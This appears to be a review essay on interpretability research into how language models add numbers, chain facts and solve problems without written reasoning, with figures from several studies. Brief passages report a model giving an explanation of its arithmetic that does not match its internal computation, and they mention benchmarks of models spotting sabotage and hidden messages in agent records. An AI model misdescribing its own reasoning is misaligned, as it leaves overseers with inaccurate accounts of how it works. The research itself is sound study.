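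*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar split in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features led to the answer for 36 + 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the tracing showed.

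The estimate can be rough. The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, so any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, which is wrong by exactly 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give the most precise description of how a model stores a number. For numbers from 0 to 99, they propose that the stream holds a combination of nine quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

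The number therefore has a position on a line and on four circles at once, a shape the researchers call a generalised helix. To test this, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix's approximation of that activation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a nine-dimensional general-purpose summary and 3.09 for a polynomial. The effect disappeared when they fitted the helix to numbers in a random order, so the helix does not fit just any data. The helix did nearly as well for subtracting 23 from a number, but worse than the general-purpose summary for multiplying by 1.5 and for dividing by five.

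A model could in principle add numbers using the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly, but for sums below 100, adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. Small errors in position matter more on a line with a hundred closely spaced points than on a circle with two or five.

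The table shows the score that four equally weighted waves would give a candidate at each distance from the right answer.

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
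| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A candidate that is off by 10 scores almost as high as the right answer, so errors of 10 should be the most common, and they are. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are 10 too low and 28 percent are 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues also found that every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10.

Missed carries would also give answers that are 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's errors of this kind were no more common in those cases. This is fairly strong evidence against column addition in GPT-J, and it comes entirely from the model's answers.

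Models learn the waves from ordinary text, not from practice at addition, and the resulting representation of numbers happens to suit addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached only 94.4 percent accuracy and developed no short waves. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54 percent from random weights, but 100 percent when they gave it number vectors from a model already trained on ordinary text. Nanda's toy network learned its circles without pretrained vectors, but its sums wrapped around, which makes circles a natural choice.

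### A sum in the middle of the network

So far, the waves and the rules could be two descriptions of the same mechanism. The more important question is whether the model computes the sum at some point and then uses it, or whether many neurons each contribute to the answer without relying on a computed sum.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found three stages at the last position. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring in the helices for the two numbers. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the sum's helix, described by nine numbers, accounted for the activation's effect better than a general 27-dimensional summary. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities from the clock algorithm.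 The sum's helix fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and they think that model probably uses additional methods.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B more closely, using questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could move six places around it.

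Feucht and colleagues found evidence for this by swapping parts of activations between questions. When they put the part that holds the sum of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually answered February. They also swapped from months to plain addition, and the model usually gave the sum, though sometimes with an extra 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Even when the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", this second kind of swap often showed that it had correctly computed 30 and that the error came in converting it to a month.

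The model adds first and then converts the sum, which we would not expect from a bag of independent rules. The intermediate result is also general, because the same activations work for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while keeping them and removing the rest of the MLP's neurons left accuracy at 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups with different periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), and each group computes the sum on a circle of that period. For example, a neuron with period 10 that responds to 06:00 also responds to 16:00. Two neurons handle odd and even sums, and without them the model shifts some probability to the neighbouring answers.

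For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons apply one set of weights to one input and another set to the other, then multiply the results. The clock algorithm's identities need such products. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both factors, so the match with the textbook formula is only partial.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports a longer sequence of stages in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes could detect the form of the problem by about layer 14 and read both the carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19, but they could read the separate digits of the sum only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the right answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31.

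This suggests a step-by-step procedure, but less strongly than the swaps do. Yan didn't intervene on the model, so the carries could be readable without the model using them. In column addition the carries should also come before the sum, but here both became readable at about the same depth. The probes for the sum chose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, so they needed only the last digit, which doesn't depend on any carry.

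### One formula or thousands of rules

The two accounts describe many of the same neurons in different words. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to sums ending in 6 as a digit-pattern rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave with period 10 that peaks at 6. Similarly, a neuron that responds to even results is both a remainder rule and a wave with period 2. The word "rules" suggests thousands of separate facts and "waves" suggests parts of one calculation, but the choice matters only if the two descriptions predict different things.

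The two accounts differ on how well a single formula should fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled every important neuron in GPT-J with the same kind of formula, a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. They replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the formula and averaged out all the other neurons. The model kept about 75 percent of the accuracy it had with the neurons' real inputs. This is a harder test than removing neurons because the calculated values have to be right, and a collection of unrelated rules would not be expected to pass it.

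However, the formula is less compact than it seems. The researchers fitted its 27 coefficients separately for each of 4,587 neurons, so it takes about 124,000 numbers to describe how the model solves 10,000 problems. A short algorithm should also explain why the coefficients have the values they do.

Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found don't fit the formula. One responds when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal and raises the score of 0, and its response doesn't follow a wave. Another responds to multiples of eight, a period that no one has listed. The ten numbers whose scores it raises most are all multiples of 16, such as 192, 384 and 768, which are common in writing about computers. This neuron looks more like something the model picked up from text than part of a method for subtracting.

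The swaps are the best evidence against a pure bag of heuristics, at least for adding small numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Putting in a different sum at layer 18 usually produces the answer that goes with that sum, which should not happen if later neurons responded only to the original numbers. The two accounts could be combined if a small group of neurons works out the sum and many later neurons turn it into the right token. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, so it could be responding to a difference that the model has already calculated. Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction, so this is a guess.

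The accounts therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues seem right that the answer comes from many small contributions rather than column arithmetic. They seem wrong, at least for addition, to describe the neurons as unrelated. They studied four operations, though, and the case for a shared method is much weaker for multiplication and division, where the helix did worse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also cites an arithmetic circuit that worked on various simple prompts but failed on word problems and code, so a single method for all arithmetic seems unlikely.

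### Larger numbers

An algorithm should keep working on numbers larger than those it usually handles. GPT-J and Pythia do badly on this test. With both numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5 percent accuracy on addition for GPT-J and 77.2 percent for Pythia-6.9B. With numbers up to 300, Nikankin and colleagues measured 23 percent for GPT-J and 30 percent for Pythia. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that improved the results considerably. But they also found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upward differently from smaller ones, even though each is still a single token. If the clock algorithm in GPT-J works mainly on two-digit numbers, it is closer to a good method for a limited set of sums than to a general procedure for addition.

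The Llama models do much better. Llama3.1-8B scores 98 percent below 100, and Llama3-8B scores 97 percent up to 300. Yan measured 97 percent for the instruction-trained Llama3-8B on problems with one to six digits. There are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But Llama3-8B splits a six-digit number into two tokens and writes a six-digit answer in at least two forward passes. It could apply the same method to each group of three digits, but it would also have to work out whether the lower group carries into the upper one. None of the interventions described here tested that step. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that give each digit its own token.

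Most of what researchers know about how models multiply longer numbers comes from wrong answers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four, and allowed no written steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in being odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance. For instance, if the right digit were 6, the model would be much more likely to write 4 than 5.

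Waves could explain this if the model tracks approximate size and parity more accurately than the exact digit, but Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The pattern didn't appear in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-4-E2B, although these got fewer than 30 percent of the products right, so many of their errors may be close to guesses. A smaller Qwen model showed a weaker pattern and was slightly more accurate overall.

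The errors were different in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places, where most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a wrong carry. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so to get the first digit right, it has to work out in a single forward pass whether adding the digits to the right will produce a carry.

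## Can a model chain facts in one forward pass?

Addition has regularities that let a model combine many rough estimates into an exact answer. Facts have far fewer. The title *Superstition* gives no clue to who the singer's mother is, so a model that completes "The mother of the singer of *Superstition* is" must either have stored the answer or look up Stevie Wonder and then his mother. Questions like this are a fairly clean test of whether a model can run dependent steps in sequence within one forward pass, as long as researchers can rule out a stored answer. Most of the progress on this question since early 2024 has come from better ways of ruling that out.

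### Finding the singer, then using him

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave three Llama 2 models 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types and tested each step separately. For the singer step, they used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" scored higher at the end of "the singer of *Superstition*" than at the same point in a prompt about *Thriller*. At the best layer, the answer to the first step scored higher for 71 percent of prompts in the model with 7 billion weights and 78 percent in the one with 70 billion, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

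For the mother step, they nudged the activation in the direction that raises the score for "Stevie", then checked whether the prediction for the whole prompt moved closer to the prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did 64 percent of the time in the smallest model and 61 percent in the largest. Both steps worked on about 40 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

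These averages combine very different types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a certain anthem, evidence for the second step appeared in more than 80 percent of prompts at all three model sizes. Other types showed almost none. Larger models got better at the first step, finding the singer, but no better at the second, using him to find the mother.

The method counts the direction of a change but ignores its size, so a pathway that barely affects the answer counts as much as one that determines it. For this reason, "moderate evidence" is about right for the second step. Yang and colleagues point out that the pathway they looked for may not be the main one behind a model's answer.

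### Running out of layers

If the second lookup is the weak point, the reason may be that it starts too late. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". They dropped any question that a model could answer with part of it missing, for example if "The spouse of *Imagine* is" already produced Yoko Ono. They then compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

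The activations were read with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe the entity the activation encodes. Across six models, the performer was readable at the end of "the performer of *Imagine*" in 41 to 78 percent of cases. In Llama 3 8B, this happened at layer 8.9 on average for questions the model got right and at layer 11.9 for questions it got wrong. When the model was right, the answer appeared at the last token around layer 13.5. A late first lookup therefore seems to go with wrong answers, but the gap was smaller in the other models and slightly reversed in two of the six.

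Back-patching, which feeds an activation from a higher layer back into a lower one, gave stronger evidence. It corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, by giving the model more layers in which to use facts it already had.

However, Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs for each position, so some corrections may be due to chance. The true share of failures caused by a lack of layers is probably lower than the reported 66 percent.

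### Questions without shortcuts

A model could also answer some of these questions from memory. *Imagine* and Yoko Ono must appear together in many documents, and dropping questions with a missing part doesn't catch every such link. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" just because her name and the country often occur together.

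Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test to avoid this. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model could guess from part of the prompt, then gave the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 models.

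On questions where the model knew both facts separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4 percent right without writing any steps, and GPT-4o got 7.6 percent. GPT-4o got 92.8 percent when it wrote out the steps. The scores without written steps were about three times as high on a similar set of questions that lacked precautions against shortcuts, so earlier successes depended heavily on shortcuts.

The 8 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. In 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96 percent, the bridge entity is a year, as in "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year was". GPT-4o got 5.7 percent of those right. On the 166 questions where the bridge entity is a country, GPT-4o got 84.5 percent right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6 percent.

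Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on questions about countries because they often meet facts about a country together, or already combined, during training. They also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often in questions about countries than in questions about years.

The training text can be checked directly for OLMo 7B, because its developers published all of it in order. OLMo knew both facts at some point for 110 questions, and it answered 13 of them correctly. In 12 of those cases, it learned the two facts before it began answering the combined question, and the starting entity and the answer had not appeared together in any training sequence. Latent chaining can therefore develop from ordinary training, but it is rare in a model of this size.

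### Facts nobody had written down

Inventing the facts gives researchers much more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 of the 693 such chains, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

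The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the 243 held-out chains was no better than chance.

The researchers tried two fixes, but neither helped the model answer the held-out questions. First, they trained the spouse facts into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplace facts into the next 12, to put the lookups in the right order. Second, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay at layer 10 when the question mentioned Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the couples used in this training but not for others.

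Models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The first case is weak evidence of chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them.

In the most informative experiment, researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a fictional person called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked about real properties of her favourite language, such as its creator or release year. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20 percent of the two-step questions without written steps. If it succeeded only on questions whose real fact it could recall, it combined the facts on about three in ten of those questions.

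No document connects Nadia with the creator of Scala, so the model can't have stored the answer. It must have used one lookup to get from Nadia to Scala and another to get from Scala to its creator. This is the clearest evidence that a language model can run two dependent lookups in one forward pass.

The paper concludes that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from ordinary pretraining. The experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the invented fact came first in all 17 sets. There are good reasons to expect the opposite order to work much less well.

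### Why a model may need to store a fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers on made-up facts and found that they learned to combine two facts only through grokking. Even then, they could not combine facts that had never been part of a two-step training question. They did generalise when the task was to compare two entities.

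Comparing two people's ages takes two lookups, which can run in parallel and use the same stored copy of the facts. Chaining facts takes one lookup after another, so the second fact has to be available in the model's upper layers. When someone asks about that fact directly, the model looks for it in the lower layers. Training puts a copy in the upper layers only if the fact has served as a second step.

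Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities. Of these facts, 95 percent also appeared in two-step training questions, while the other 5 percent appeared only on their own. The table shows how this network and a looped version did on new two-step questions. "Practised" means that the fact came from the 95 percent.

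| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised | Improves, but later | 97% |
| Practised | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

If the ordinary network had seen a fact only on its own, it could use that fact as the first step of a chain but not as the second. This is close to what we would expect if the network stored two copies of its facts in different layers, except that it could use a fact in the first step without having practiced using it there.

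The researchers then looked for the cause. In two-step questions, the bridge entity could be read from the activations by layer 5, and the answer emerged in the layers above. In one-step questions, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only had to pass it to the output. To check this, the researchers fitted a linear map from layer 5 activations to final-layer activations. The map worked almost perfectly for one-step questions but much less well for two-step questions, where the upper layers still had to look up the answer.

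In the earlier example, learning "Hay was born in Showing" stores the birthplace in the lower layers, where the network can find it after reading the name "Hay". In the question about Russ's spouse, the network identifies Hay only in its middle layers, after the lower layers have finished. Nothing in training required the upper layers to store Hay's birthplace.

This may also explain why training the birthplace facts into higher layers of Llama 3 8B did not help. The facts were at the right depth, but the model had still learned them from questions that contained the name "Hay". The upper layers had to retrieve the birthplace from the vector that the lower layers produce for "Russ's spouse", which could be quite different from the vector for the name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* proposes almost the same explanation, that the form in which one lookup outputs an entity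 may be unsuitable as input to another.

Zhang and colleagues measured this mismatch in their network by comparing a bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with its vector at layer 1 when the input named it. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003. In the looped version of the network, it was 0.81.

The account also fits the result with Nadia and Scala. Pretraining text mentions a well-known programming language in many ways, including indirectly, so the model has probably had to use facts about it as second steps. A made-up fact about Scala wouldn't have that advantage. If this account is right, a model taught the name of a company's new chief executive should sometimes answer "Where did the company's chief executive study?", since the new fact comes first. It should usually fail on "Who runs the company that makes this phone?",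 where the new fact comes second.

### Reusing the same layers

The looped network reused its four lower layers in place of the four upper ones, so every stored fact was available in both passes. This removed most of the problem without any training on two-step questions about the unpractised facts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more direct fix, training the upper layers on the unpractised facts presented as activations instead of words. This helped a lot too, but it required an extra stage of training.

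Results were weaker in more realistic conditions. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, a looped network modelled on Llama got 74 percent right when only the second fact was unpractised and 62 percent when both were. These networks were also tiny and were trained on hundreds of thousands of two-step examples.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights across layers. It found that having a general circuit for combining facts sped up the learning of new facts only in some set-ups, and that the networks' ability to transfer the skill between domains remained limited. It also found that a network could reach its late jump in accuracy without using the general circuit, and could form the circuit without a late jump if it had enough examples of both separate and combined facts.

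The training data may be the larger obstacle for language models. Pan and colleagues review work suggesting that ordinary text contains too few combined facts, relative to separate ones, to make a network switch from memorising to chaining. Adding artificial combined facts can make it switch. They also cite a study in which the amount of data needed to learn chains of k steps grew exponentially with k, though starting with short chains reduced that amount considerably.

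### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A model that can chain two facts may also have a direct route to the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, and both contributed to the answer.

One would expect both the direct and two-step paths in a residual stream, where components can each raise the score for "Austin" in parallel. The model may therefore both reason and remember when answering a single question. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is unsurprising, since Texan cities often appear in the same texts. For an obscure pair of entities, the model would presumably have to rely on the two-step path alone.

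Having two paths makes experiments harder to interpret. If researchers remove the knowledge needed for the first step and the model still answers correctly, the direct path may be strong enough by itself. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this for some questions. Such a result doesn't show that the model never uses the first step.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

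Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to describe latent reasoning as one lookup after another, because most studies stop at two steps. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps that the models had answered correctly.

For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was readable at the position of the starting entity from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer was readable at the last token from layer 10.1, which is the order expected if the model works through the chain. For four-step questions, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2, before the first of the three bridge entities, which was readable from layer 5.6. The model therefore can't have reached that early answer by working through the chain.

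The researchers propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. They call the early answer an "intuition-like" signal. To test whether it matters, they added noise to the starting entity in one run and copied activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, a better model, the last tokens mattered much less.

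This supports the view that weaker models lean on direct associations when a chain gets long, but it is less convincing as a general account of how models answer multi-step questions. Choosing the four-step questions that a small model got right probably favours guessable answers. If a chain ends with "What is the official language of that country?", "English" is a good guess before any lookup. Only 42 four-step questions were suitable for GPT-J and 275 for Llama 3 8B. Readings from early layers are also noisy, although the researchers found the same reversal in Llama 3 8B on four-step questions after filtering them.

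### Longer chains in stronger models

Models have become better at this since 2024. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested models on chains of natural facts without letting them write out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025, got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4, released the same year, got 31 percent and 7 percent. His questions differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the change from 8 percent to 60 percent doesn't measure progress. But it is no longer accurate to say that the best models can barely chain two facts.

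A two-step question has one link between facts, and a three-step question has two. If each link worked independently with the same probability, Gemini 3 Pro would get 0.60 × 0.60, or 36 percent, of three-step questions right, and Opus 4 would get about 10 percent. The actual figures are a little lower, at 34 and 7 percent.

If a model memorises composed answers instead of chaining lookups, its accuracy should drop more steeply with each added step, because the number of possible questions multiplies. With ten relations, a store large enough for 60 percent of all two-step questions would cover only 6 percent of three-step ones. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it assumes that the test questions are a random sample of all possible chains, which they surely aren't. A model could also combine the two methods. If it has memorised who Stevie Wonder's maternal grandmother is, it needs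 only two lookups to answer a three-step question about the mother of the mother of the singer of *Superstition*.

### Serial lookups or a broader store of facts

The experiment with Nadia and Scala shows that models don't always answer two-step questions by retrieving stored answers, but it doesn't show that they have a general procedure for following chains. Such a procedure would let a model use any fact it knows at any point in the chain. The models in these studies could use some facts only as first steps, did far better with countries than with years, and usually lost accuracy with each added step.

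The evidence better fits a mix of chaining and memorization. A model stores many facts in its lower layers and a second copy of some of them in its upper layers, in a form that lets it use the result of an earlier lookup. It may also store common combinations directly, such as the link from Dallas to Austin. The computation is serial when the model looks up one fact in the lower layers and the next in the upper layers, but the facts it can chain this way depend on which ones training happened to duplicate.

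Under this account, larger models could improve at two-step questions without becoming more algorithmic. They have more room to store second copies of facts and composed answers, and more training text to learn both from. Extra layers would also help by leaving more room for a second lookup when the first happens late. We can't tell which of these caused an improvement from accuracy alone.

Editing a single fact would be a better test. Yang and colleagues noted in their study of Llama 2 that editing a basic fact cannot change the answers that depend on it if the model recalls those answers instead of inferring them. If an edit changed Stevie Wonder's mother, a model that chains facts should also change its answer to the question about *Superstition*, while a model that stored the composed answer should keep giving the old name. A model with two copies of the fact might do either, depending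 on whether the edit reached the copy in its upper layers, so researchers would also have to check which layers the edit changed.

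## How much models solve without writing out steps

Most researchers use the time a person would take as a common scale for comparing how far a model gets in one forward pass on many kinds of question, not only chained facts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR lets models write out any number of steps, but other researchers have since measured the time horizon of models that have to answer at once.

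In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. A model estimated the human times, so the figure is approximate.

### A scale in human minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions in subjects such as maths, programming and general knowledge. Its main results use only benchmarks with short answers, because a model that writes a whole program can use its comments as a chain of thought.

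For some benchmarks they had data on how long people take, and for others they timed a few people themselves. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln t + b

The horizon is the t at which p is one half, which equals e^(−b/a). The slope a is negative because models do worse on longer tasks.

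Without written steps, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes (95 percent interval 50 seconds to about an hour). Across models, this horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days), and the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days in separate domains. METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written steps. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

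Another measure of difficulty, which doesn't rely on human times, is the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time is 437 days. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 does 1,500 steps without writing them out, since many of o3-mini's tokens are ordinary words or checks of earlier work.

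In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that Opus 4.7 did well on tasks under a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but badly on five-minute tasks. Another traced the long end of the curve to a single short-answer benchmark, in which the model must spot sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. Ward and colleagues replied that leaving out any one benchmark barely changes the trend. When they used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was similar (349 days), but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days.

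The sabotage benchmark suggests a more basic problem with using human time as the scale. A person reads a long record line by line, which takes a long time, but a transformer processes all of it in parallel. Human time therefore doesn't distinguish work that a model can do in parallel from work that it has to do in sequence. A puzzle that takes a person two minutes of deduction may need more serial steps than an hour of reading.

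### GPT-6 Astra

The same team tested OpenAI's newest model on 37 of the benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). Astra got at least 98 percent right on ten of them, which left the fitted curve of success rate against task length almost flat. The fitted success rate fell only from 80 percent on one-minute tasks to 50 percent on tasks of two and a half hours. With a curve this flat, a small change in the data greatly changes the estimated time horizon.

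To steady the fit, the team added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on maths alone. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon and that any horizon it does have is probably above 8 minutes. That seems safer, since replacing the ten invented benchmarks with three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, raises the estimate to 43 minutes.

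The raw scores are more informative. The table averages the accuracies the team reports for each domain, counting every benchmark equally. The figures in the sabotage row are the share of cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Domain | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 5 | 39% | 89% |
| Language and strategy | 4 | 59% | 82% |
| Puzzles | 6 | 19% | 42% |
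| Programming and cybersecurity | 6 | 63% | 78% |
| Maths and science | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Spotting sabotage | 5 | 66% | 76% |
| Hidden messages in text | 4 | 81% | 81% |

The biggest gains came on tasks that the team describes as needing serial reasoning. Astra correctly answered every question in a test of chained lookups with up to ten links, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63 percent. Part of the difference may come from Astra's prompt, which included a new instruction to answer from immediate recall that helped.

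A chain of ten links can also be followed in fewer than ten steps. If the whole lookup table is in the prompt, each entry can find the entry two links on, then four, then eight, much like merging the cup moves in pairs. Puzzles may be harder to shorten in this way. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each deduction narrows the next, and 1.5 minutes on sudoku. On the sabotage records it was 2.6 hours, more than 600 times as long as on KenKen. One would expect this spread from a very wide network with limited depth.

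### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Researchers can give a model more parallel computation without more depth by placing filler tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, contain no information about the question. The model processes each one through all its layers and can use this extra processing to look things up or calculate. Because the researcher chooses the filler in advance, the model can't use it to carry a result from its last layer back to its first, as it can with a word it writes itself.

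Written reasoning would multiply the serial depth, but filler, like any longer prompt, hardly changes it. So if filler makes a model get a question right, the model already had enough layers for that question. It lacked room for the calculation or a way to move information between positions.

Repeating the question also adds positions, and it lets information pass between words in ways that dots don't. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so in "the mother of the singer of *Superstition*", nothing the model computes at the word "singer" can depend on the song's title. In a second copy, the computation at every word can draw on the whole first copy.

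In early tests, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's chain of thought with dots and saw no gain, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) later showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small transformers could learn to use dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve without intermediate tokens. In one task, as the news site The Decoder describes it, the model has to find three numbers that add up to zero. Ten numbers contain 120 possible triples, and a network can check each one independently, so the task suits extra parallel computation. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required training on worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

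By 2025, large models could benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt found that filler helped Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro answer questions that chain facts together, and that repeating the problem helped recent models with maths. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34 percent on three-step questions with 300 counting tokens before the answer and 18 percent without them.

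### What happens across the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute on filler tokens. One of their four tasks was a small system of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Solving this takes four dependent steps, from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped by similar amounts, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, because those positions have no access to later text.

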